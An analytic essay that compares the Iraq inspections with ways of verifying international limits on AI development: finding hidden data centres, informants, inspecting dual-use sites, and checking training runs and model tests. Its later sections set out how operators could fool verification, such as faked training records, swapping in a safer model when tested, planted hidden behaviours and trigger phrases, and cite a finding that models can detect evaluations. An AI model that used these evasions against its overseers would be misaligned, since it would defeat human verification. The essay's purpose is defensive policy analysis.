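| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Only 3 per cent of smaller American commercial buildings have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment |
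| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor condensers | 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have similar units |

In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was small and included no deliberate concealment. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is trying to hide them, although 100,000 would be difficult to hide. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 10,000 chips would reach Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10^24 operations in about three days. Satellites might therefore be adequate for verifying an agreement on the very largest training runs, but they would be a weak check on a halt.

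A state could also hide a data centre in an unusual location. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site for 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible but would be very hard to run, because AI training needs so much hands-on maintenance. Maintenance would be much easier in a mine, and easier still in a data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff would attract no attention.

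### Searching the electricity grid

Electricity records can reveal sites that are too small for satellites to detect. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines a covert training run spread over many sites with 16 H100s each, the largest group that Scher and colleagues' draft would leave unregistered. With cooling, each site would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, so it would be hard to hide on a home's meter.

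A training site would also stand out on a small business's meter, because it would run day and night. A standard measure of how steadily a site uses power is its load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. Businesses typically have a load factor of about 0.5, while a training site's would be close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that used at least 50 kilowatts on average, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9.

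Electricity utilities already look for hidden users of power. In the early 2010s thieves in British Columbia were taking about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, mainly to grow cannabis. Parshall estimates that they had some 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount recorded on customers' meters, which is a material balance for electricity. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

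The method works less well if the chips sit behind the meter of a much larger user, such as a factory. Parshall assumes that a host using at least five times as much electricity as the chips could mask them, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. If *k* of *N* possible hosts conceal chips and inspectors visit *n* of them at random, the chance of missing all *k* is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*. The next table applies this formula to an invented total of 100,000 possible hosts. It assumes a two-year run, with each chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and ignores the extra computation that splitting up a run requires.

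| Size of the covert run, in operations | Sites of 16 H100s needed | Visits for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 | 63,000 |
| 10^25 | 25 | 11,300 |
| 10^26 | 248 | 1,200 |

Spreading a training run over more sites makes each site harder to detect, but it gives inspectors more chances to find one. A low limit on training compute is therefore the hardest to enforce through site visits, because a run that exceeds it needs few sites. Parshall finds that in many scenarios inspectors would need to make visits on the same scale as American workplace safety inspections, about 30,000 a year. At the other extreme, a run of 10^27 operations at a single site would need at least 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough to hide that, so inspectors could visit them all.

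Parshall mainly considers private groups hiding from a government that wants to catch them. A government hiding its own project could order the utility to falsify its records, or generate power off the grid, which Parshall's analysis leaves out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers could power a very large data centre.

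Most published estimates of the chance of detection, including those above, cover a single method. The chance that all methods together would expose a state's covert project depends largely on what intelligence agencies can do, and *How to Catch a GPU* says this is hard to estimate from public information.

### Hussein Kamel's defection

A person who has worked on a secret project can reveal it even if the building looks ordinary. The most senior Iraqi to do so was Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industries since 1987. In August 1995 he fled to Jordan with his brother and their wives, both daughters of Saddam Hussein. Ekeus and a representative of the IAEA went to Amman to interview him. Kamel recognised Ekeus's interpreter as one of his own agents and refused to talk until the interpreter had left the room.

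After Kamel defected, the Iraqi government led UNSCOM to a chicken house on a farm that supposedly belonged to him, where crates held some 40 tons of documents, photographs, videotapes, computer disks and banned components. Iraqi officials blamed Kamel for hiding it all. American and Jordanian officials later said that Kamel's information on the weapons programmes was of limited value. The defection was useful largely because Iraq expected him to reveal its secrets and wanted to disclose them first.

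Kamel also told the interviewers that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's chemical weapons. "All weapons—biological, chemical, missile, nuclear—were destroyed," he said. *Newsweek* reported in March 2003 that the inspectors had kept this secret, hoping to bluff Saddam into revealing more. By then President George W. Bush and senior members of his administration had repeatedly cited Kamel as evidence that Iraq still had such weapons. The Iraq Survey Group's search later supported Kamel's statement that they had been destroyed.

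Kamel's defection only partly supports Vice President Dick Cheney's 2002 argument that defections had often revealed more than inspections. UNSCOM had exposed the purchases of growth media, and five weeks before the defection Iraq had admitted making biological agents for an offensive programme. The IAEA had held proof of the nuclear weapons programme since 1991. But UNSCOM had not established that Iraq had put biological agents into bombs and warheads, and it did not know about all the agents and sites. It also lacked the documents that later exposed secret purchases and false missile counts. In January 1999 UNSCOM itself divided the history of the inspections into the periods before and after Kamel's departure.

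Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, after intermediaries promised that Saddam would forgive him. Gunmen killed him and his brother within days.

### Curveball and the weighing of insiders

The American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. German officials questioned the engineer, code-named Curveball, and passed on what he said, but did not let the CIA interview him until 2004. By then American intelligence had circulated almost a hundred reports based on his account, and Secretary of State Colin Powell had described the laboratories to the Security Council in February 2003.

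Curveball had named a site where trucks carrying the laboratories supposedly drove in and out of a building. Satellite images showed a wall across the route. Some analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to mislead anyone studying the images. UNMOVIC's inspectors went there a few days after Powell's speech and found that the wall was permanent, but this did not change US officials' minds. In 2011 Curveball admitted that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam.

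Kamel and Curveball both had reasons to shade the truth, so a source's motives cannot settle whether to believe him. Their cases suggest some more useful rules:

- Interview the source directly, and treat a second-hand account as a lead until somebody can.
- Trace every report to its origin. A hundred reports from one man are still one man's word.
- Ask for details that inspectors can check, such as a building's layout or a machine's serial number, and lower confidence in the source if they turn out to be wrong.
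- Keep the whole account, including the parts that contradict what the agency expects to hear.
- Find out when the source last had direct access to the project.

The wall shows why inspectors are valuable even when intelligence supplies the lead. Without inspectors at the site, an analyst could keep explaining the discrepancy away. An insider's story about a training run would be harder to check, because the operator might have deleted the model before inspectors arrived. Inspectors would have more to check if the insider could name the building, the chip supplier and the delivery dates.

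### Whether AI insiders would come forward

Large AI projects have many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who built or maintained the data centres. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 94 per cent. For a project of 30 people, it would be 26 per cent.

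The Iraqi case shows the risk of relying on such figures. By the same calculation, a biological programme with 150 scientists and senior technicians had a 78 per cent chance of producing an informant, yet UNSCOM exposed the programme mainly through suppliers' records. The calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to inform, but Saddam's government could punish informants' families, and people who share that fear do not decide independently. A state running a covert AI project would also choose its staff for loyalty, watch them closely and tell each of them as little as possible.

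*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes paying informants, as the American securities regulator does. The regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But those whistleblowers report companies to their own government, which protects them. Someone who exposed a secret government project to a rival state could face imprisonment or worse for espionage. There would also be no fine to share, so the parties would have to set up a fund in advance. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, which might matter more to them than the money.

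An informant would also need a safe way to talk. Encrypted messages are of little use to people whose computers and offices are under surveillance. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit a building the inspectorate controls. If everyone goes and every visit is the same length, their government cannot tell who reported something. The inspectorate could also show employees the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. An engineer who knew nothing about a violation might still notice that the declared number of chips was wrong.

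A state could leave the covert project's staff off the list of people who have to attend. Inspectors could look for missing names in publications and on social media, and an impostor sent in someone's place might report the deception. This would not help much with people recruited in secret who had never worked publicly on AI. Scher thinks the number of researchers who matter is plausibly in the thousands or tens of thousands, so intelligence agencies could watch for well-known ones who suddenly stopped publishing or changed jobs.

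Rewards may also attract people who make up allegations, as Curveball did. Baker and colleagues propose paying only after an allegation has been independently confirmed. They also propose agreeing in advance on what an informant can disclose, so that reporting a violation does not become a way to steal a company's models or code.

Interviews can produce information even when nobody volunteers it. Tucker credits important breakthroughs to UNSCOM's repeated interviews with Iraqi weapons scientists over several years, in which inspectors pressed them on inconsistencies. Coached officials sometimes revealed information by accident. But Iraq generally allowed inspectors to question only a few senior engineers and technicians at each site. An AI agreement would therefore need to let the inspectorate choose whom to interview and speak to them without an official in the room.

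National intelligence agencies could recruit sources and intercept communications without the inspected state's consent. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies. Other countries would depend on American or Chinese intelligence, which they might not trust after the spying through UNSCOM. Applying the rules above could make the evidence more credible to them.

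### Projects that need few chips and few people

Some AI research would be very hard to find by any of these methods. Scher reports a study of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half of them needed less computing capacity to develop than 8 H100 chips provide, and a single server contains that many. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

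A covert team working on one server would eventually need more chips to build a more advanced AI, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. It could use a hidden data centre or one that inspectors already monitored. Scher therefore suggests checking the code of large training runs at monitored sites for unpublished methods. This could stop the team from applying its discoveries at those sites, but it would not reveal a training run at a hidden one.

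A legal ban would discourage many people from doing frontier AI research. Scher guesses that it would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also applies to researchers who respond to law and stigma, and a government running a secret programme could promise to shield its researchers from both.

As AI systems take over research, a secret project will need fewer human experts. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then mainly need chips and a capable model, so interviews with researchers would become much less useful and finding secret data centres would matter more.

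Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training from its own copy, but it would need people to do this, and they might inform on it. There would still be other human witnesses, including the officials who ordered the project, the suppliers who sold the equipment, and the workers who installed and repaired it. A whistleblower programme that covered only AI researchers would miss most of them. An electrician may not know what a model is being trained to do, but could tell inspectors which factory has far more cooling than it needs.

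## Inspecting dual-use sites and testing what is found there

Finding the right building did not prove what Iraq used it for. UNSCOM's inspectors first visited Al Hakam, the main factory of Iraq's biological weapons programme, in September 1991. They were suspicious immediately, but Iraq did not admit the factory's purpose until July 1995.

### Al Hakam, from declaration to demolition

Iraq built its Al Hakam biological weapons factory in 1988, in the desert 60 kilometres south-west of Baghdad. Foreign contractors had exposed the purpose of Iraq's main chemical weapons complex, so Iraq kept foreign contractors away from Al Hakam and ordered the equipment in other organisations' names. Suppliers could not get export licences for large fermenters (tanks for growing bacteria), so Iraq brought some from a veterinary laboratory. UNMOVIC dates the first botulinum toxin there to early 1989 and the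 first anthrax to 1990. The coalition did not know what the factory was and did not bomb it in 1991, and no government named it to the inspectors as a suspected site.

Inspectors learned of Al Hakam in May 1991, when Iraq declared it as a civilian plant that would later make vaccines or single-cell protein, an animal feed made of microbes. The first biological inspectors reached Iraq in August. By then workers had decontaminated and renovated the buildings, rearranged the equipment and removed the documents, and officials had prepared cover stories.

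The September team took several samples from the equipment, and one national laboratory found no biological weapons agents in them. But the team's report described features that were unusual for a feed plant. Air-defence units surrounded it, some buildings resembled bunkers, and the different areas stood far apart on a site of about three kilometres by six. Iraq had built the plant very hurriedly, and the product made little economic sense. The inspectors thought Iraq might have intended the plant as the next stage of its weapons programme, but they had no evidence that Iraq had already used it for that programme. UNSCOM made one limited visit in 1992 and another in 1993, and began regular monitoring in 1994.

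Meanwhile, Iraq made the cover story partly true. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* records that Al Hakam produced 9.8 tonnes of feed in 1993 from brewery waste brought in by tanker. From 1992 it also made a bacterial pesticide. Iraq planned a fermenter there that would yield 500 tonnes of feed a year, although Rehab Taha, a senior scientist at the site, put the country's needs at 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes. In May 1995 the site held more than 400 kilograms of a nutrient broth unsuitable for making feed.

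Two months later, under pressure over missing growth media, Iraq admitted that Al Hakam had made weapons agents. UNSCOM ordered all work there to stop in December 1995 and supervised the site's demolition in mid-1996.

### Why the inspectors could not prove it

Iraq had more than five months between Resolution 687 and the first samples at Al Hakam, which was enough time to clean the site thoroughly. The cleaning was more effective because inspectors tested only equipment, which Iraqi workers had good reason to clean well. In 1996 inspectors sampled Al Hakam's waste dumps, and some samples contained raised levels of anthrax spores. UNMOVIC thought that wider sampling earlier could have improved the chances of detection, though by 1996 Iraq had told inspectors where the dumps were.

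UNSCOM used a single laboratory, so nobody checked the negative result. This probably mattered less than the cleaning, since UNMOVIC acknowledges that even extensive sampling might have found little with the methods of the time. But a laboratory result carries scientific authority, and the inspected state can cite a negative one in its defence.

The inspectors also assumed that Iraq would follow safety standards like their own. The team, which included some of the best scientists in the field, expected an advanced programme that produced viruses or dried bacteria. Such work needs strong containment to protect the staff, and Al Hakam had very little. But Iraq was making liquid bacterial agents there and accepting a moderate risk that some would escape into the air.

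The negative samples seemed to support the argument about containment. One team's internal report concluded that Al Hakam was unsuitable for making biological weapons, which infuriated some of the team's members and UNSCOM's analysts, according to a former official.

AI inspectors could make a similar mistake if they assumed that every serious training run needs the fastest available connections between chips. A state willing to accept a slow and wasteful run could use equipment that an engineer from a leading company would dismiss. UNMOVIC recommends that teams include specialists in the declared activity, who can judge whether a site's design, staff and budget suit that activity. At a data centre, people who have run commercial AI services would fill this role, working alongside people who have trained large models.

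### The pesticide powder

The pesticide gave UNSCOM a physical clue. Its active ingredient was *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterium that kills insects, and Iraq could have produced anthrax by the same process with minor changes. Tucker reported in 1996 that the factory's spray dryer, which turns wet bacteria into powder, could make particles too small to settle on crops but the right size to stay in the air and reach deep into the lungs.

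Samples from June 1995 seemed to support this. In five of six dried samples, most particles measured between 1 and 10 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Laboratories also found that almost all the bacteria lacked the gene for the toxin that kills insects. The Iraqi researcher who developed the pesticide said farmers disliked it because it blew about in a cloud.

UNMOVIC later doubted both findings. It attributed the fine particles mainly to the clay that workers mixed with the bacteria, although nobody had reported the size of the clay particles or the proportion of clay in the powder. The bacteria could have lost the toxin gene as they multiplied, and UNSCOM had not sampled the original culture to check. Inspectors found no trace of weapons agents when they tested the spray dryers in 1996, and they never found evidence that Iraq had produced dried agents.

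UNSCOM was therefore right about the factory, but one of its reasons may have been wrong. Measuring the particles in the clay sample it had taken might have settled the first doubt, and a sample of the original culture might have settled the second. AI inspectors who find an unusual pattern of power use will likewise need to compare it with measurements taken during permitted work on the same equipment.

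### Al Dawrah, a real vaccine plant

Al Dawrah, in the suburbs of Baghdad, had none of Al Hakam's oddities. A foreign company had built it in the late 1970s and early 1980s to make vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease, which is endemic in Iraq. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq suspended vaccine production there and made botulinum toxin instead. It added several partitions but changed very little else.

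Inspectors began visiting the plant in September 1991 and recognised that it could make weapons agents. They judged it legitimate because they saw no changes to its original design, and they took no samples until 1995, the year Iraq admitted what it had done there. Inspectors then found anthrax bacteria in two fermenters and a mobile storage tank, which suggests that the plant had made more than botulinum toxin. The traces had apparently survived for about five years, so earlier sampling might well have exposed the weapons work.

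Short-term conversion of a civilian site is harder to detect than a dedicated weapons factory because most of what the owner says about the converted site is true. Iraq had to invent reasons for the location, layout and budget of Al Hakam, a dedicated weapons factory, and they were unconvincing. The Al Dawrah vaccine plant had a real product and a foreign designer who could vouch for the plans. The only signs of its misuse were residues and a gap of some months in vaccine production that occurred before any inspector arrived. UNMOVIC warns that newer equipment could make detection even harder, because some systems clean themselves and others use disposable parts.

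### UNMOVIC's corrections

UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* draws several lessons from these cases and from a later dispute over traces of nerve agent on missile warheads. One is to take samples routinely and as early as possible, without waiting for a specific suspicion. Inspectors took no samples at Al Dawrah because it looked innocent. An AI inspectorate should likewise collect records from every large data centre on a regular schedule, starting as soon as the agreement takes effect. Asking for records would then not imply suspicion of the operator, who would also have less time to delete them.

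UNMOVIC also required at least two approved outside laboratories to analyse each sample independently. It gave one portion to Iraq, kept another for reference, and took responsibility for the conclusions itself. Two teams, perhaps one chosen by each side, could likewise test an AI model independently. Baker and colleagues suggest backup tests that use separate chips and different questions. Different questions matter because two teams that use the same weak test will probably miss the same ability.

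Another correction is to keep samples until scientists develop more sensitive tests. For AI, this would mean storing the model, its training code and its data. Baker and colleagues add that secure storage could deter a long-running violation, since the operator would not know what a future test might reveal. But a stored model would also be a target for theft. A vault that needs both sides' consent to open would reduce that risk, but either side could then block a later test.

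UNMOVIC's last correction is to separate collecting facts from assessing them. The first teams at Al Hakam and Al Dawrah did both, and their judgement that a site was legitimate could discourage further sampling. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* adds that UNSCOM's small staff knew the sites at first hand but had little time for deeper analysis. UNMOVIC therefore created one division for inspections and another for analysis, and planned to rotate people between them. But while inspectors were working in Iraq, the divisions competed for the few experienced staff.

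In an AI inspectorate, inspectors at a data centre could report their measurements, and separate analysts could compare these with staff lists, purchases and power records before reaching a conclusion. Experienced people would be at least as scarce as they were for the Iraq inspections. The analysts would also need to know how the inspectors took each measurement, or they could misread it, as UNSCOM may have misread the pesticide powder.

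### Recording what a data centre does

Data centres resemble Al Dawrah more than Al Hakam. An operator can switch from permitted to prohibited work by loading different software, without altering the building. An inspector who visited during a prohibited run would see and hear the same equipment as on any other day.

The switch can also be brief. If inspectors visit a vaccine plant on 12 random days a year, and it makes a weapons agent for three months, they have about a 97 per cent chance of visiting at least once during that time (1 − 0.75^12). A data centre with 10,000 H100s would reach Scher and colleagues' ceiling in about three days, and the same number of visits would have only about a 9 per cent chance of falling within them.

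Inspectors therefore need a continuous record as well as visits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes installing devices on every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. The devices would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. Months later, inspectors could choose any stretch of traffic and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility. Computers there would check whether the data matched the hashes and whether the declared work accounted for it.

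Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the equipment. The design uses optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, so that the operator can see exactly what the inspectors receive. The equipment would also change the timing of messages and overwrite the parts of each message where the operator could hide data, such as unused header fields. Some of this requires random numbers. To produce them, each side would commit to a value before seeing the other's, so that neither could control the result.

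The proposal has large gaps, most of which Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge. Someone would have to guard the building against secret cables and transmitters, and the devices would reveal nothing about undeclared data centres. They would not directly prevent a prohibited run, though they would make it hard to send the results out unnoticed. The proposal is a design specification, but its developers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

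Taps between the chips would show more of the work, but Baker and colleagues calculate that the data from one tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds or less, so inspectors could store only a random sample. Power sensors produce far less data and could help distinguish kinds of computing, which draw power in different patterns. But an operator might find a way to imitate the pattern of permitted work. Inspectors would still have to visit to check the seals, sensors and cables.

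### Re-running part of a declared computation

A record of activity is useful only if inspectors can check what the operator says about it. They could check a declared training run by repeating randomly chosen segments, each running from one saved copy of the model to the next.

The amount of computing needed to repeat part of a training run could be manageable. Suppose a run of 10^24 operations is divided into 10,000 equal segments, and inspectors repeat 300 of them, or 3 per cent. This would take 1,000 H100s about 21 hours if each performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Checking 3 per cent of a run of 10^26 operations would take the same chips about 87 days. Repeating 300 smaller segments would take less computing, but the operator would have to save the model more often.

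Baker and colleagues explain that a successful repetition is not enough. Inspectors also need to know that the operator could not have produced the same records without doing the declared training. They describe several ways to cheat:

- An operator could join records from different training runs. The records would be false only at the joins, and a random check of 300 segments out of 10,000 would have a 3 per cent chance of including a single false join. A quick test of every segment for sudden changes in the model would work better.
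- The operator could choose or arrange the training data so that the model appears to develop as declared. Inspectors could require a random order, but this does not suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates new data as it trains.
- Code that claims to train a model could simply copy in weights that the operator had prepared earlier and hidden in the data.
- The operator could declare useless calculations, or claim to have run the same job more often than it did, to account for computing time spent on something else.

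To make copied weights harder to hide, inspectors could require training code to follow a fixed form:

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ)

Here *W*ᵢ is the set of model weights at step *i*. The gradient *g*ᵢ describes how small changes to the weights would affect the model's error on that step's data, and *u* is a simple rule that turns the gradients so far into an update. Inspectors would calculate the gradient independently and run the operator's code in isolated parts. An operator who wanted to insert false values would then have to disguise them as ordinary training instead of just overwriting the weights.

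Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and Baker and colleagues accept that someone may find new ways around them. Even an honestly reported run may not repeat exactly, because different chips give slightly different results and some calculations vary randomly. In some training experiments, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. Inspectors would still have to decide how much difference to allow, and a cheater could try to stay within that limit.

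Re-running a computation also does not show what else the operator did. Al Hakam did make animal feed after 1991, so an inspector who repeated that process could have confirmed the declaration without learning about the anthrax. To rule out other work, inspectors would also have to account for all of the chips' time.

### When a test finds no dangerous ability

Inspectors may also need to test the finished model, because a correct training record does not show what the model can do. Such a test is a form of sampling. Testers might give the model a few hundred tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and use the results to judge how it would handle all the tasks a user could set. Success at a dangerous task is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but failure may mean only that the test was inadequate.

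The testers may have written poor instructions, allowed too little time or left out tools that a real user would have. They may also have stopped too early. A model that succeeds at a task once in a hundred attempts on average has a 37 per cent chance of failing all of the first hundred (0.99^100).

The operator could also interfere with the tests. Baker and colleagues describe code that switches to a safer model whenever a question concerns safety, and training data that plants a hidden behaviour in the model. Iraq cleaned its fermenters to similar effect, but an AI operator can restore the dangerous version as soon as the testers leave.

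A model may detect that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though less well than people could. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model behaves during a test as it would with a real user, although detecting a test does not necessarily change its behaviour.

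Several precautions would make a negative result more convincing:

- Use hashes to confirm that the tested model is the one the operator actually runs.
- Include a control model that has the dangerous ability but whose developers trained it to hide it. If the testers miss the ability there, their negative results on other models mean little.
- Give a copy of the model some extra training on similar tasks, to see whether the ability appears with little effort.
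- Make the tests look like ordinary requests, and mix them with real ones where privacy rules allow.
- Report the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, so that others can judge what the test could have found.

The test questions should stay secret, since an operator who knew them could train the model to fail. The operator will also want to be sure that the testers cannot steal the model. Confidential Computing, a security feature of some chips, is meant to meet both needs by running an agreed program on data that neither side can read and releasing only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips would withstand a determined state.

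An ability that appears only after a secret phrase would be harder to find than one that appears occasionally, because repeating the test would not help unless a tester happened to type the phrase. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding it by examining the training data and code, if somebody had preserved them.

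## Judging whether a capability is absent

A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that nothing is there, because the inspectors may have searched badly or in the wrong place. A test that finds no dangerous ability in an AI system has the same weakness. In Iraq this mattered most for the nerve agent VX, which Iraq had made before 1991. Iraq later told inspectors, apparently truthfully, that it had none left, but it could not prove this.

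### The VX that Iraq said it had dumped

VX is a lethal nerve agent that can enter the body through the skin. In 1991 Iraq declared that it had only studied VX in the laboratory. UNSCOM uncovered evidence of much more, and Iraq raised the declared amount to 0.26 tonnes in March 1995 and 3.9 tonnes in 1996.

UNMOVIC's working document *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (6 March 2003) sets out Iraq's account of what happened to its VX. Iraq said it had discarded 2.4 tonnes in 1988 because the agent had degraded, and had secretly destroyed the other 1.5 tonnes in the summer of 1991. UNSCOM took samples where Iraq said it had dumped the VX and found breakdown products of the agent, so Iraq had evidently dumped some there, but nobody could tell how much.

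Iraq had almost no records of its VX work in 1990, and said it had destroyed the rest. To support this, it produced handwritten notes of oral orders to remove any evidence of VX. As proof that no VX had remained, it also produced storage inventories from around the end of 1990 that listed none. But by Iraq's own account, it still had the 1.5 tonnes then, either as VX or as the chemical it made VX from. The inventories listed neither, so they were clearly incomplete and could not show that Iraq had nothing else.

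In February 2003 Iraq proposed a way to measure the VX it had poured into the ground. UNMOVIC doubted that the result would be accurate enough, and even an accurate result would not have shown whether Iraq had made more VX and kept it. VX made by Iraq's simpler method spoiled within about one to eight weeks. Iraqi scientists had also made a purer kind on a small scale, and with a stabiliser it might still have been usable in 2003. UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq had made much of this purer kind before the 1991 war. However, Iraq could not account for all of the main ingredients, and in 1998 an expert meeting had concluded that it could have made 50 to 100 tonnes of VX before 1991.

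Laboratory tests did not settle whether Iraq had put VX into missile warheads. Iraq said it had put VX only into three bombs and a rocket, for tests. In the spring of 1998 UNSCOM collected fragments of missile warheads that Iraq had secretly destroyed, and an American laboratory found traces of degraded VX and a stabiliser on them. Iraq disputed the result, and three national laboratories then analysed other fragments. According to *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work*, all three found a decontamination compound, but only one found a possible breakdown product of a nerve agent. That chemical could also have come from an ingredient of the agent or, some experts thought, a detergent.

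The results do not strictly contradict each other, since the laboratories tested different fragments. UNSCOM first checked the warheads in 1992 but did not sample them thoroughly until 1998. Even if the American laboratory was right, it had shown only that Iraq lied about filling warheads before the 1991 war, not that Iraq still had VX.

### How secret destruction made a true claim unprovable

The problem extended well beyond VX. According to an UNSCOM account reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq's first declarations in 1991 concealed two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons. Iraq told the Security Council in 1997 that it had kept no written or visual records of destroying them, because it had not expected to have to prove it to anybody.

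How well inspectors could check Iraq's claim to have destroyed weapons depended on what was left of them. *Disarming Iraq* (Conetta, 2003) reports that UNSCOM accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles Iraq had imported, and dug up enough remains to verify at least 43 of the 45 chemical and biological warheads Iraq said it had destroyed. UNSCOM could not verify the destruction of 15,900 empty munitions, because Iraq said it had melted them down and had only ingots to show. It was even harder to verify the destruction of liquids poured into the soil.

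Iraq made this worse by lying about how the destruction had happened. It declared that it had destroyed 15 special warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991, and submitted a document to prove it. An aerial photograph from that day showed no warheads and no destruction there. Iraq also showed inspectors where it said it had destroyed missile launchers that July. When photographs contradicted this too, it changed the date to October. Officials coached witnesses to support the false date until August 1997. At some sites Iraq planted, moved or removed fragments.

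Inspectors could learn very little from the missing records. Iraq would have said it had no records whether it had secretly destroyed all its weapons or kept some. Witnesses could have helped, but Iraq had already coached some to lie. If inspectors had watched the destruction in 1991, they could have counted the weapons, recorded serial numbers and measured the liquids beforehand.

Conetta also doubts that Iraq could have produced a complete account even if it had wanted to. He points out that the American defence department had lost track of 1.2 million protective suits in peacetime. This is a fair reason not to expect perfect records, although Iraq's were worse mainly because its officials had destroyed or falsified them.

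### What UNMOVIC told the Security Council

On 14 February 2003, after 11 weeks of work in Iraq, UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, reported more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites (Blix, 2003, *Briefing of the Security Council*). All of them were without notice, and he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where the inspectors were going. The inspectors had taken more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples, and the results so far were consistent with Iraq's declarations. The only banned chemical or biological weapons they had found were a small number of empty chemical munitions.

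Blix also said that many banned items were still unaccounted for. His main example was an Iraqi air force document suggesting that Iraq had used 6,526 fewer chemical bombs in the Iran-Iraq war than it had declared. The unused bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Iraq replied that the officer who compiled the document had no figures from three airbases, whose records were lost in 1991. Blix told the Council that the agent might exist but that nobody should assume it did. He said Iraq should either hand it over or provide credible evidence that it did not exist.

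In its March document, UNMOVIC grouped about 100 unresolved issues into 29 clusters. For each cluster it suggested what Iraq could do, partly so that Iraq would not face new demands after meeting the first ones. Some of the suggestions were simple, such as naming the officer who had compiled the air force document. Others required evidence that probably no longer existed. For example, Iraq was to show that it had made no more than two batches of VX between mid-1988 and the Gulf War, but it said it had destroyed many of the records from that period.

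Two days before Blix's briefing, Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who had taken part in secretly destroying chemical weapons. Blix thought interviews with them could be useful, but UNMOVIC had little time to conduct them before it left in March.

In June, after the invasion, Blix again told the Council that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion that something exists" just because it was unaccounted for (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003).

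### How the gaps became stockpiles

The White House (2003) drew a different conclusion from Blix's February briefing. Its spokesman noted the same day that anthrax and VX were unaccounted for and said the world had "great cause for concern about Saddam Hussein possessing weapons". President Bush and others later said that everyone, including the UN, had been wrong about Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) replied that UN inspectors had never said Iraq had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

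American intelligence agencies had already used the gaps in Iraq's accounts to estimate its chemical stockpile. Their joint National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 put it at 100 to 500 tonnes, "much of it added in the last year". According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an inquiry that President Bush ordered, analysts based the lower end of this range on a 1999 estimate. That estimate had used irregularities in Iraq's accounts to put the stockpile at 10 to 100 tonnes, and had added that Iraq could make another 200 tonnes from ingredients that were unaccounted for. For the upper end, analysts considered factors such as the size of Iraq's stockpile before the Gulf War. The agencies acknowledged in the 2002 estimate that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile.

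The claim of new production came mainly from satellite images. At ammunition depots, analysts saw a type of tanker truck that Iraq had used to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. They inferred that the trucks were moving chemical weapons again, then that Iraq had distributed such weapons to its forces, and finally that it must have made more. All three inferences depended on the trucks. The United States had also more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites from 2001 to 2002. Analysts did not know this, so they mistook some of the increase in images for an increase in activity.

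The disputed VX result had a similar effect. UNMOVIC treated it as an open question, but American analysts believed it proved beyond doubt that Iraq had put VX into warheads. They then took Iraq's denials as evidence that it was still hiding part of its chemical programme.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

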